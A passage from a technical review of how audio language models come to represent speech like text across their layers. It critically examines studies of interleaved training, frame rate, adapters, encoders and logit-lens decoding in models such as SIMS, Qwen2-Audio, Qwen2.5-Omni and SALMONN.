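| Pretrained | Speech and text, never mixed | 0.2 | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Pretrained | Speech only | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
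| Random | Speech and text, never mixed | 0.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
| Random | 1/3 interleaved | 0.0 | 2.2 | 15.6 |

In this setting, high top-ten recall requires both pretrained weights and interleaved data. Recall is about 49% when pretrained versions are trained with one or two thirds interleaved data. It stays below 4% for pretrained versions without interleaving, and is about 2% with interleaving from random weights.

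The order of the low scores means little. In the randomly initialised model with interleaving, the top 30 contains the unspoken answer to a prompt 24% of the time and the spoken word 16% of the time. A model that was decoding speech would include the spoken word more often than the answer. These lists probably contain common words regardless of the input.

The logit lens may also miss text-like states in the models trained without interleaving. In speech-only training, a text token is never the right prediction, so training pushes the scores of all text tokens down. A speech state could resemble a text state even if the lens shows only speech units. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the states directly in Spirit LM and also saw no rise in similarity without interleaving.

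### The collapse at five sixths

The 2.7% recall when five sixths of the data is interleaved is hard to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave too little pure speech and text. But recall falls by 46 points when the share of pure sequences only halves, from a third of the data to a sixth. The test prompts are also shorter than a typical spoken stretch in the interleaved data, so the model has trained on plenty of speech of that length.

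A faulty training run could also produce such a collapse. Maimon and colleagues lowered the learning rate for their largest runs because training had become unstable. But Sternberg and colleagues say all their models performed as expected on standard speech benchmarks. If that includes the five-sixths model, that model may process speech well without representing words in a form the logit lens can decode. The latent lens or a probe could test this.

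The figure comes from a single run, as does every other row of the table. The two versions with one third interleaved data have nominally the same recipe, yet their recall differs by 13 points. Training length may explain some of this difference. Maimon and colleagues report $5.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations for their Llama-based model, or about 3.1 billion tokens at the usual six operations per parameter per token. Sternberg and colleagues' settings for their own versions allow at most 1.3 billion tokens. The gap between 49% and the low scores is far larger than 13 points, and the results without interleaving agree with Spirit LM's. The five-sixths result has no such support, so it is too early to conclude that there is a best share of interleaved data.

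### What text pretraining adds

The random-start results should also be treated with caution, because 1.3 billion tokens are far too few for a 3-billion-parameter model to learn a language well. Nguyen and colleagues trained a randomly initialised version of Spirit LM on 100 billion tokens, about 76 times as many. They tested it on Topic-StoryCloze, which measures how often a model gives the true ending of a short story a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing would score 50%. With a spoken story and written endings, the random-start model scored 88.1%, compared with 88.6% for the pretrained one. With a written story and spoken endings, the random-start model scored 70.2% and the pretrained one 72.7%.

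A model can therefore learn to connect speech and text without starting from a pretrained model if it trains for long enough. A third of this model's training sequences were text only, so it could learn to predict text in the same run. Nguyen and colleagues did not report its layer-by-layer similarity, and it might connect speech and text in some other way. It also lacked most of the knowledge that pretraining provides. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 25.8%, about chance, while the pretrained version scored 36.9%.

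The quality of the text model matters too. Maimon and colleagues found that when training started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, interleaving beat speech-only training on story completion after only 5,000 steps. With the smaller and weaker OPT-125M, interleaving did worse than speech-only training at every budget except the largest, where the two were about equal. This fits the idea that interleaving helps by letting speech reuse existing text predictions, though these results are task scores, not measurements of hidden states.

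### Why transcription pairs align less

Nguyen and colleagues found that speech and text states were less similar with word-level transcription than with interleaving, especially in the early and middle layers. This was true even though word-level transcription gives the model every word in both forms, with the written word just before its own speech units (written "the", spoken "the", written "cat", spoken "cat").

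This is probably because the model doesn't need to extract meaning from speech when it trains on the pairs. It can predict the next written word from the earlier written words, ignoring the speech units between them, and it can predict the units from the spelling that precedes them. In an interleaved sequence, the spoken words have no written copy, so the model has to use the speech.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version on whole sentences paired with their recordings, both from speech to text and from text to speech. The table shows accuracy on Topic-StoryCloze and the error rate in transcribing clear LibriSpeech recordings after ten examples. The error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

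| Mixed speech and text data | Spoken story, written ending | Written story, spoken ending | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 88.6 | 72.7 | 21.9 |
| Interleaved plus sentence pairs | 86.1 | 71.6 | 6.0 |
| Sentence pairs only | 71.8 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Word-level transcription | 71.9 | 57.5 | 113.2 |

The model trained only on sentence pairs transcribes far better than the model trained on interleaved data, but is much worse at continuing a spoken story in writing. Adding the pairs to the interleaved data cuts transcription errors to less than a third and barely affects story continuation. A model can evidently learn to transcribe speech without learning to use it as it uses text.

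The timing of the switches between speech and text also matters. *Scheduled Interleaved Speech-Text Training for Speech-to-Speech Translation with LLMs* (2025) reduces the share of text during training until only speech remains. Speech and text representations still end up more similar than in a baseline without interleaving, but translation gets worse if the inserted text does not line up with the words it replaces. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports that fine interleaving improves spoken question answering by 3.1% on average over coarse interleaving. Fine interleaving is harder in models that take continuous vectors from an encoder. According to *Rethinking Speech-LLM Integration for ASR* (2026), the encoder has to process many short audio segments separately, and the padding around them can exhaust GPU memory.

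### The correlation with factual knowledge

Sternberg and colleagues tested factual knowledge from speech by checking whether a model gave a true spoken sentence, such as "The color of a banana is yellow", a higher probability than the same sentence with a false ending, such as "red". Accuracy on this test had a rank correlation of 0.70 with recall of the current word and a correlation of 0.65 with recall of the next word.

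The reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from 14 models. These models are not fully independent, since several share a base model and most of a training recipe. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 would be roughly 0.27 to 0.90.

A difference between two groups of models could produce the whole correlation. Suppose seven models score high on both measures and seven score low on both, with no relation between the measures inside either group. The expected rank correlation is then about 0.75. A value of 0.70 might therefore show only that pretrained, interleaved models score higher on both measures. A correlation among models with the same recipe would be more informative.

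Both measures also come from the same synthetic prompts, so a model that processes the synthetic voice poorly will tend to score badly on both. Sternberg and colleagues treat the result as an association and note that randomly initialised models recover some words despite having little factual knowledge.

### Models that write and models that speak

Most of the evidence for a late separation comes from models that predict speech units. The table summarises the profiles from the earlier comparisons.

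| Model | Shared layers predict | Near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from Xiang and colleagues | Text | Cosine similarity keeps rising |
| Qwen2-Audio | Text | CKA is highest at the last layer |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text; a separate network produces speech | Best word match at layer 22 or 27 of 28 |
| SALMONN | Text | SVCCA similarity falls slightly |
| SIMS (Llama 3.2) | Text and speech units | Speech units dominate again from about layer 26 of 28 |
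| Predecessor of *MOSS-Speech* | Text and speech units | Similarity drops in the last three of 28 layers |

SALMONN is the exception, although its curve is the least reliable in the table. Lee and colleagues suggest that the curve drops slightly because SALMONN has to produce text, but results from the other models that produce text do not support this.

The training loss helps explain why text-writing models show no late separation. It covers only the written reply, so the model makes no prediction from the last layer's vector at a speech position, and no later layer attends to that vector. The pretrained weights still produce a vector suited to predicting the next text token at each position. In SIMS, however, the model must use the vector at a speech position to predict the next speech unit.

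### Separate late layers for speech

Because of the late drop, the OpenMOSS team split the end of *MOSS-Speech* into separate four-layer branches for text and speech. Both branches start from the pretrained weights of Qwen3-8B, so the speech branch begins as a copy of layers that predict text.

The split helped only a little. When the team trained all weights from the start, adding it raised accuracy on spoken StoryCloze, a harder version of the story test, from 55.8% to 56.6% and on MMLU from 61.0% to 62.1%, while the score on one of the two Chinese story tests fell slightly. Each figure comes from one run, and the extra branch adds parameters. Freezing the text model while the new speech parts trained, and only then training everything, helped much more, bringing StoryCloze to 63.1% and MMLU to 66.5%. During the frozen stage, the speech parts have to produce states that the existing text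 layers can process, which may align speech with text more effectively than separating the outputs. These comparisons measure task scores, so they do not show whether the split kept speech and text states similar through more layers.

Cuervo, Moumen and colleagues (2025), in *LF²AR*, did measure this. They adapted SmolLM text models to speech units, using interleaved data, and gave speech two extra layers before the text model and two after it. They also let the output layers draw on earlier states directly. At position $i$, these layers receive the last shared state plus a weighted sum of the states from all $L$ layers up to that point,

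$$\bar{c}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\omega_i^{(l)}c_i^{(l)},$$

with weights $\omega_i^{(l)}$ that depend on the input. The team then trained versions with each part removed and compared them layer by layer, using the 360-million-parameter text model.

Without the separate output layers, speech and text states for the same word became less similar in the deepest shared layers, and the speech states there became worse at predicting the next written word. The similarity measure was a plain cosine with no comparison to non-matching words, but the next-word prediction measurements do not have this weakness and support the same conclusion. Cuervo and colleagues found the same loss of next-word information in the deep layers of Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice, two larger models that predict speech units without separate output layers.

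Removing the direct access to earlier states had an even wider effect. More detail about the sound remained throughout the shared layers, and similarity to text fell. Predicting the next unit in the middle of a word requires information about which sound the model has just reached. Without direct access to earlier states, all the shared layers have to carry that information. Speech output can therefore reduce convergence in the middle layers too.

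With the shortcut, the output layers relied mostly on early states and the deepest one, which they tended to use around word boundaries. After some further training, Cuervo and colleagues could skip the deeper shared layers at many speech positions. Topic-StoryCloze accuracy changed by less than a point, and generation ran 1.9 times as fast. The text-like states therefore seem to matter mainly for choosing the next word, while much simpler information is enough to continue that word's sound.

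### Speech input or speech output

In a model such as SIMS, a speech position nearly always has to predict another speech unit, so a late return to speech could come from either the input type or the output type. Models that take in speech but output text separate the two, and most show no such return. Cuervo and colleagues kept the speech input and varied where in the model the output is prepared, and the late decline in the shared layers depends on that location. Together, these results make speech output the more likely cause of the late separation.

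The early separation between speech and text comes from the input. Cuervo and colleagues found higher word-level similarity when they placed all four extra layers before the text model than when they placed them all after it. Placing them all after it gave better predictions of the next word and the next speech unit. Splitting the layers between the two ends gave the best task scores. With a written story and spoken endings, for example, the split version scored 80.9%, compared with 76.8% with all four layers at the start and 70.6% with all four at the end.

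Evidence from a text-to-speech model is harder to interpret. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) breaks the hidden states of CosyVoice3 into features and checks whether each is most active at text or speech positions. At layer 16, 76% of the features are most active at speech positions, as one would expect if the late layers prepare speech output. At layer 23, the last layer, 83% are most active at text positions. The paper suggests a return towards the text vocabulary, but the sequences sampled at that layer were much shorter and consisted mostly of the written prompt, which could explain the reversal on its own.

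Models that output only text can still treat spoken and written questions differently in their late layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Hsu and colleagues measured how far the right answer's probability exceeded the strongest wrong answer's, averaged over the last six layers. This margin was 0.135 higher with text for the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only in writing, and 0.230 higher with speech for the 107 it answered correctly only from speech. Such a difference is almost inevitable when questions are grouped by which version succeeded. The margin was also measured just before the reply, where the model has to produce text for both versions, so it shows a difference in the answer rather than a return to speech.

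A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same recordings, once with a loss on speech units and once without. If speech output causes the late separation, only the version trained with that loss should show it. Cuervo and colleagues come closest, but their layer-by-layer comparisons use a model far smaller than most audio language models.

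## Sequence length, timing and encoder design

Speech takes up more positions than its transcript, each word arrives gradually, and an encoder processes the sound before it reaches the language model's first layer. Any of these could delay or weaken convergence. Most comparisons between models can't separate their effects, because two audio language models usually differ in encoder, adapter, language model and training data. The table lists the main comparisons and what each one holds fixed.

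| Study | What changes | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Frame rate | Encoder, language model, bits per second | Accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | Encoder | Language model, frame rate | Accuracy |
| Hsu and colleagues | Playback speed, pauses or number of positions | Model weights, questions | Accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | Position before or after the adapter | Model, recordings | Similarity of utterances |
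| Xiang and colleagues | Language model | Encoder, adapter design, training data | Similarity of utterances and words |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Nearly everything, across four models | Test items | Similarity of words |

The experiments that change length or encoder on purpose measure answers, so they bear on convergence only indirectly.

### Frame rate with a frozen language model

Ye and colleagues froze both Whisper's encoder and the text model Qwen3-4B and trained only the parts that connect them, about 100 million parameters. Since the language model can't adapt to speech, these parts have to convert the encoder's output into a form that layers trained on text can already process.

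A convolutional layer shortens Whisper's 50 vectors a second to the chosen frame rate, and a quantiser turns each result into a code. To keep the amount of information constant, Ye and colleagues split the code into groups and varied their number:

$$R = r\,n\,\log_2 K.$$

Here $r$ is the frame rate, $n$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of options per group, which is 4,096, or 12 bits. The total $R$ is always 600 bits per second. Without the extra groups, low frame rates fail because the positions cannot hold enough information. With a single code of 4,096 options per position, transcription got much worse below 12.5 Hz, and with 262,144 options it did so below 6.25 Hz.

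| Frame rate (Hz) | Positions per text token | Bits per position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.1 | 12 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 12.5 | 3.8 | 48 |
| 6.25 | 1.9 | 96 |
| 4.17 | 1.3 | 144 |
| 3.13 | 0.94 | 192 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 240 |
| 2.08 | 0.63 | 288 |

Transcription worked at every rate, with word error rates between 5.97% and 8.16% on the harder LibriSpeech test set and the best results from 12.5 down to 4.17 Hz. Turning text into speech got steadily worse as the rate fell, and much worse once speech had about as many positions as text or fewer. Answering spoken questions in speech worked best at 4.17 and 6.25 Hz, and scores differed by up to a factor of four across the rates. At 4.17 Hz, the model correctly answered 23.3% of Llama Questions, a general-knowledge test. Adding a training loss that rewards similar middle-layer averages for speech and text raised this to 30.7%.

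The 50 Hz result is the most interesting for convergence because the model transcribes and synthesises speech well at that rate but answers questions poorly. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the length of the spoken question. But the answer is also speech at 50 Hz, so a ten-second answer requires 500 correct predictions in a row. They also trained the model to answer in text but evaluated only its spoken answers. Scores for the text answers would show whether the question or the answer causes the poor performance.

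Speech output probably also explains much of the decline at the lowest rates. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small transformer that predicts the code groups with a single linear layer at 4.17 Hz, the error rate for synthesised speech rose from 1.83% to 10.17%, although the frozen language model was the same. The difficulty of predicting such dense codes is weak evidence of how well the model processes them as input.

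The sweep also can't separate the effects of shorter sequences from those of denser positions, since the two change together at a constant bit rate. The best rate might be different with 300 or 1,200 bits per second.

### Stretched text and repeated words

To investigate why the best rate is slightly above the text rate of 3.32 tokens per second, Ye and colleagues stretched and shrank written questions by interpolating between neighbouring text vectors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU stayed above 50% when the input was 0.8 to 2.2 times its original length, but dropped sharply at shorter lengths. They argue that 3.13 Hz pushes many fast utterances below this range, while 4.17 and 6.25 Hz keep almost all utterances within it.

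The argument works for 4.17 Hz but less well for 6.25 Hz. At 3.13 Hz, an utterance falls below 0.8 positions per text token if it has more than 3.9 text tokens per second, which is 18% above the average. At 6.25 Hz, it exceeds 2.2 positions per token if it has fewer than 2.8 tokens per second, which is 14% below the average. Unless speaking rates are very lopsided around the average, 6.25 Hz should put about as many utterances outside the range as 3.13 Hz does. At 12.5 Hz the average utterance is far outside the range, yet transcription at that rate is among the best. The trained connector probably explains this, because it can learn to spread words over positions in a way the layers can handle, while the stretched text had no such training.

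Hsu and colleagues lengthened text more crudely, by repeating every word. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on written SpeechMMLU questions fell from 73.9% to 67.4% with two copies of each word, 57.3% with four and 51.2% with eight. On BBH, it fell from 62.4% to 53.5% with eight copies, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Speech in this model takes up seven or eight positions per text token, about as many as text repeated eightfold. The model still answers 70.2% of the spoken SpeechMMLU questions correctly, about three points below its score on text, so length alone can't cause most of the damage from repeating text. Its training data included plenty of long speech but hardly any text in which every word occurs eight times.

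### Adapters that shorten speech

According to Lee and colleagues, length adaptation is crucial for reducing the gap between speech and text. They compared speech with text just before and after the part of each model that shortens the speech. Similarity rose slightly in SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, and only for languages with large or moderate amounts of training data. It rose most in SONAR, which pools a whole utterance into one vector.

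These results are weaker evidence about length than they seem. SONAR's developers also trained its pooled vectors to match across speech and text, so the pooling itself may explain little of the match. Lee and colleagues averaged each sentence's states before measuring similarity, which removes the difference in length. An adapter that only averaged neighbouring pairs of vectors would halve the sequence length but leave this overall average unchanged. The small rises in SeamlessM4T and SALMONN must therefore come from what the adapters learned to do with the content.

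An adapter can also shorten speech by content instead of by time. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) describes one that assigns a weight to every speech vector and adds up the weighted vectors until their weights total 1, which marks the end of a token. Suppose five vectors have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The total passes 1 at the third vector, so the adapter uses 0.2 of that vector's weight to complete the first token and carries the other 0.2 over to the next. The second token is complete at the fifth vector, with 0.1 left over. At the end of the recording, the adapter turns the remainder into a final token only if its weight is at least 0.5.

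With this design, slow and fast speakers produce about the same number of positions for the same sentence, which a fixed window can't do. The design would also simplify the similarity tests, since each speech position should correspond to one text token without a separate matching step. However, training already uses the transcript to match speech to tokens, so high similarity at the input would partly reflect that training.

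### Attention over a longer input

Before a model answers, its last prompt position collects information from the question through attention. Hsu and colleagues counted how many positions it takes to cover 90% of that attention in Qwen2.5-Omni. Across 100 SpeechMMLU questions and all attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention weights), speech typically needed 2.20 times as many positions as text in layers 7 to 21 and 3.74 times as many in layers 23 to 28. Speech needed more positions than text in 78% of the combinations of head and layer in the earlier range and 86% in the later one. The difference was much larger in a few heads chosen as examples, where speech needed 101 positions and text needed 8.

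Much of this follows from the length of the input. The spoken question has seven or eight times as many positions as the written one, so attention spread evenly over it would cover seven or eight times as many. The measured ratios are smaller, so the heads may be drawing on fewer words in speech than in text, with each word taking up several positions. An exact comparison isn't possible because the count includes written parts of the prompt that are the same for both versions and pull the ratio towards 1.

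Wider attention also doesn't predict which spoken questions the model gets wrong. For 750 BBH questions, Hsu and colleagues computed how evenly the late layers spread their attention over the speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.732 for questions the model got right and 0.728 for those it got wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant once they weighted the four task categories equally.

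### Faster playback, fewer pauses, merged positions

If length does harm, shortening the speech should help. Hsu and colleagues shortened the BBH speech in three ways. They played the recordings 1.2 times as fast at the same pitch, cut out pauses, or merged similar speech positions inside the model. The merging averaged pairs of states that pointed in similar directions, in layers 8 to 22, and left about 56% of the full sequence.

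They looked for questions that the model answered correctly from text but incorrectly from speech, and counted a repair when the change made the speech answer correct. One protocol allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens and produced 178 such errors. The other used identical instructions for speech and text, a 256-token limit and a stricter reading of the answers, and produced 233.

| Change | Repaired, of 178 | Repaired, of 233 | All wrong answers turned right | All right answers turned wrong | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
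|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster playback | 61 | 113 | 151 | 129 | +2.2 (−1.1 to 5.4) |
| Pauses removed | 68 | 104 | 139 | 126 | +1.3 (−1.9 to 4.5) |
| Positions merged | 26 | 99 | 139 | 154 | −1.5 (−4.8 to 1.8) |
| Whisper transcript | not tested | 181 | 219 | 119 | +10.0 (6.7 to 13.4) |

The last three columns cover all 1,000 questions under the second protocol. Faster playback corrected more than twice as many errors as merging under the first protocol, but the two methods were statistically indistinguishable under the second. The apparent advantage of shortening the sound itself therefore depends on how the test is run.

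Giving the model a transcript clearly improved accuracy, but none of the methods for shortening the speech did. Each method introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

Many repairs may come from the model guessing again rather than from the shorter input. Every question in this test has two possible answers, and on the web-of-lies questions, which cause most of the gap, the model answers only 52% of the spoken versions correctly, barely better than chance. If any change to the recording made it guess again, about half its wrong answers on those questions would become right. Hsu and colleagues have no control that alters the recording without shortening it, such as slightly slower playback or a second synthetic voice. Under the first protocol, faster playback did repair 50 of the 123 errors for which Whisper's transcript was correct, so the repairs aren't limited to unclear recordings,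 but they could still be the result of new guesses.

The durations of the recordings aren't clear evidence of a length effect either. Questions the model got right only in text lasted 23.6 seconds on average, compared with 22.4 seconds for those it got right in both speech and text. But the questions it got wrong in both were shorter still, at 21.5 seconds.

Hsu and colleagues did not measure whether compression makes speech states more similar to text states. Frame rate alone does not seem to determine how similar they are. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni both use a 25 Hz frame rate and an encoder derived from Whisper, yet only Qwen2.5-Omni has a clear band of high similarity in its middle layers.

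### What a model can know partway through a word

A language model processes the positions of a spoken word from left to right. Its state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ can depend only on the encoder outputs up to that position:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(e_1,\dots,e_i), \qquad e_j = E_j(a).$$

Here $e_j$ is the encoder's output at position $j$ and $a$ is the recording. At the first position of "kingdom", a strictly left-to-right model has only the opening sound and the preceding words. A few positions later, the word could still be "king". If the speaker says "king", the model can't determine that the word is over until it has processed what follows.

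Whether the model is strictly left-to-right depends on the encoder. Whisper's encoder normally attends to the whole recording, so $e_i$ can contain information about sounds after position $i$, and the language model might identify a word at its first position. HuBERT also uses context from both sides, but in SIMS and similar models each position carries only one of about 500 units, or roughly 9 bits, which leaves little room for information about the rest of a word. Words should therefore become readable at later positions in models with speech units than in models with continuous vectors, though no study has compared the two on this.

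For models with speech units, Sternberg and colleagues measured how often the logit lens recovers a word from different positions within that word. The table gives the percentage of words whose correct token is in the top ten in at least one layer. "Average position" is the share of a word's positions that meet this criterion.

| Model and interleaved share | First position | Average position | Last position | Last quarter | Any position |
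|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS, Llama 3.2 (1/3) | 9.2 | 22.9 | 33.9 | 38.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (2/3) | 5.8 | 16.6 | 24.6 | 27.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (1/3) | 1.8 | 12.1 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 32.9 |

The first position is the worst in every model, as expected. Sternberg and colleagues add that inexact word boundaries and short silences may lower this figure further. In the two Llama models, the last position is well above average. This is consistent with the results for Spirit LM, where similarity to text was highest towards the end of the word.

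The Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern. Its first and last positions are both below average, so the word must be easiest to read somewhere in between. Even in the Llama models, many of the recovered words never appear in the last quarter. The share is 37% in the SIMS model and 41% in the other Llama model, compared with 55% in the Qwen model.

Some of these words are probably recognisable well before they end, and the states at the last positions may already be starting to represent what comes next. There are also more chances to recover the word with the lens at the earlier positions, so the 37% to 55% may overstate how often words fade. Measuring recall at each fraction of a word's length would show where it peaks.

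### "King" before "kingdom"

In some recordings, the decoded word gets longer as the speech goes on. Sternberg and colleagues found "king" before "kingdom", "why" before "white", "lie" before "lime" and "pack" before "Pakistan". They present these as exploratory observations and do not count how often they occur.

The examples suggest that the model starts from sound rather than spelling. "Kingdom" begins with "king" in both sound and spelling, but "white" begins with "why" only in sound, and "Pakistan" has no "ck". The model apparently finds a written word that fits the sounds so far and replaces it when more sounds arrive.

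If a measure compares every speech position of a word with the word's text token, a state that resembles "pack" in the first half of "Pakistan" counts as a mismatch, even though it is text-like and a sensible interpretation of the sounds so far. Such a measure could show weak similarity in a model whose states resemble text throughout.

### Words in the encoder

Encoders that use context from both sides show a different pattern within words. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) studied ten encoders trained without transcripts, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. Using about 7,000 spoken instances of 500 words, they measured how strongly the vectors at different points in a word correlated with its identity. The centre was the most informative, and a single vector from there did as well as the average over the whole word. This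 would be expected if vectors draw on sound from both directions, since a vector at the centre has more of the word close by than one near either end.

These encoders also represent more than the sound of words. Pasad and colleagues averaged the vectors of each spoken sentence and checked whether sentences that people rated as similar in meaning had similar averages. The best averages came from two models that had also learned from images. Their correlations with the human ratings were close to the 0.64 that one of these models reached with a separate vector trained to represent the whole utterance. Counting the words that two transcripts share gave 0.4, and a text model gave 0.77. Some of the resemblance to text could therefore already exist in the encoder's output, even when the encoder was never trained on transcripts.

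How much information about pronunciation, grammar and meaning a language model receives from a speech encoder depends on which encoder layer its developers use. This information was strongest in layers 5 to 7 of 12 in the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, but closer to the output in HuBERT and WavLM.

Whisper, by contrast, learned from transcripts. Billa trained a probe to predict how often each letter occurs in an utterance. Unlike the spelling probe described earlier, it doesn't need one position per letter, so models with low frame rates are at less of a disadvantage. The table gives the share of variance the probe explains.

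| Layer | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 31 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In Qwen2-Audio, the information is present at the input and doesn't grow, while in Ultravox it more than doubles by the middle of the language model. This gives some support to Billa's view that the encoder does more of the recognition in Qwen2-Audio and the language model does more in Ultravox. The support is modest because the probe never explains more than a fifth of the variance. The two models also differ in language model and training, so the difference can't be attributed to the encoder and adapter alone.

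Ye and colleagues compared encoders while keeping the frozen language model, the 4.17 Hz frame rate and the alignment loss the same. The model answered 30.7% of Llama Questions correctly with Whisper, 27.3% with WavLM and 25.7% with HuBERT. The researchers suggest that Whisper does best because training on transcripts brings its vectors closer to the meaning of text. This is plausible, but the five-point difference between Whisper and HuBERT is only 15 of 300 questions, and its 95% margin of error is about seven points if the runs are treated as independent samples. There is stronger evidence that a frozen text model can use speech from encoders trained without transcripts, such as WavLM and HuBERT.

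Xiang and colleagues instead varied the language model and kept Whisper, the adapter design and the training data fixed. In all eight training runs, the similarity between averaged speech and text representations rose with depth. The general shape of the curve therefore doesn't depend on which of these four language models receives the speech, though a different encoder might change it.

### Adapter design and the depth of the best match

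Mousavi and colleagues propose that the adapter and the encoder's training determine the layer at which speech and text representations match best. In their account, this layer comes earliest in Qwen2.5-Omni because its developers trained the encoder, adapter and language model together. Qwen2-Audio peaks later because it has no learned adapter, so the matching has to happen in its language model. Audio Flamingo 3's adapter reshapes the speech so heavily that the model needs most of its layers to match it to text again. SALMONN peaks last because its encoders are frozen and its adapter discards most of the timing.

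Their own results don't support this order. On LibriSQA, Audio Flamingo 3's best layer (20) comes before Qwen2.5-Omni's (22). SALMONN is last only by raw layer number. As a fraction of each network's depth, the order is Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio on LibriSQA, and Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN, Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio on MMAU.

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni are the fairest pair to compare, because both have 28 layers and language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Audio Flamingo 3 peaks two layers earlier than Qwen2.5-Omni on LibriSQA, but five layers later on MMAU and one layer later on IEMOCAP. If the adapter determined the depth of the peak, the same model should peak first on every task. The task changes the peak layer at least as much as the adapter does. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering is only consistent with an effect of encoder design and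 that no controlled comparison establishes one, but the data don't clearly show even that consistency.

### SALMONN at three positions a second

SALMONN compresses its input the most of the four models, with about 88 speech positions for one recording where the others have about 800. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that its states preserve the rough order of the speech but can't be matched to exact tokens in the transcript.

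They base this on two scores. ALAS is good if the correct token is among the most similar ones, while the mean reciprocal rank is high mainly when the correct token comes first. SALMONN's ALAS on LibriSQA is 1.14, which they call moderately poor. Its mean reciprocal rank is 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for the other models.

But an ALAS of 1.14 is about chance level, so the correct token is not usually near the top. The reciprocal rank of 0.20 is somewhat above chance, which is 0.13 for 30 tokens. A model that found the right region but missed the exact word should show the opposite pattern, with an ALAS clearly better than chance.

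Mousavi and colleagues also point to a path through SALMONN's similarity grid that roughly follows the true timing. The method that finds this path forces it to move forward through the transcript from beginning to end, so even a grid of random numbers would produce a path roughly along the diagonal.

SALMONN's failure on the wrong-transcript test doesn't support the claim either, because the same failure would occur if the states encoded only rough position, or nothing that this test can detect. SALMONN's windows keep the order of the speech by design, so the region may well be recoverable in some other way, but the similarity scores don't show it.

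In the sweep by Ye and colleagues, a frozen language model could still transcribe speech at 3.13 positions a second, with an error rate of at most 8.16% on the harder test set. SALMONN's poor match to individual tokens may therefore be due more to windows that span two words, or to how its adapter was trained, than to its rate of three positions a second.

### Three accounts of Qwen2-Audio

Several studies of Qwen2-Audio seem to disagree. Billa reports that text is readable from its first layer. Mousavi and colleagues find the best match to text at the model's last layer on both tasks that depend on wording. Hsu and colleagues call the model a "representation failure" because its speech and text states have little in common until near the final layer.

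| Study | Measure | Near the input | Middle | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Characters that a trained probe spells correctly | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Billa | Tokens from the logit lens that occur in the transcript | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Hsu and colleagues | CKA with the best text layer, SpeechMMLU | low | at most 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | ALAS, LibriSQA | worse | worse | 1.02 (best) |

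The results are compatible because the probe can detect words in states that don't resemble text, while the other three measures depend on that resemblance. All three are at their best near the final layer. Speech seems to enter Qwen2-Audio with much of its wording already recognisable, and only the late layers give that wording a text-like form. The probe's score falls in those layers, perhaps because text-like states represent whole words or predictions instead of individual letters.

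"Representation failure" is too strong a name for this. Qwen2-Audio loses 43 points on SpeechMMLU when the questions are spoken, but Mousavi and colleagues found that on LibriSQA it answered 57% of questions correctly from the recording and 56% from the transcript. If the lack of a middle band made the model unable to use speech, it should lose accuracy on LibriSQA too. Its 2.2-point gap on BBH isn't evidence either way, because the model did no better than guessing in a rerun with 300 two-choice questions, scoring 49% from speech and 42% from text.

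Billa attributes the early readability in Qwen2-Audio to a "cross-attention encoder", but the model's technical report describes pooled Whisper vectors that enter the language model as ordinary input positions. Mousavi and colleagues describe the same design and add that the developers trained the encoder further during pretraining. That extra training more likely explains why the vectors are so word-like.

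Sources also disagree about which language model Qwen2-Audio contains. To test whether Qwen2-Audio behaves like a cascade, Billa combined Whisper with Qwen2-7B, assuming this is the text model inside Qwen2-Audio. But Qwen2-7B has 28 layers, and Billa's own probes of Qwen2-Audio reach layer 31. Mousavi and colleagues name the older Qwen-7B, which has 32 layers. Chance-corrected agreement between Qwen2-Audio and this cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on three text-based tasks, compared with 0.75 to 0.93 for Ultravox and its own cascade. Billa takes the lower figures as a sign that Qwen2-Audio processes audio differently, but they could equally come from comparing two different language models.

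## Interventions that test whether the shared states are used

Giving Qwen2.5-Omni a Whisper transcript corrects many of its errors on speech, but this changes the input. To test whether a model uses the text-like states it forms, researchers have to change those states and measure the effect on the answer. Similarity and decoding can't show whether the model uses them. For example, the later layers may not use the words that Sternberg and colleagues decode from a middle layer.

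Interventions need controls too. Almost any large change to a network's states lowers accuracy, so a drop is weak evidence that the model uses the shared states unless an equally large change of another kind lowers accuracy less. A rise is more informative, but as with the sped-up recordings, some of it may come from the model guessing again and getting some answers right by chance.

### Turning speech vectors towards text

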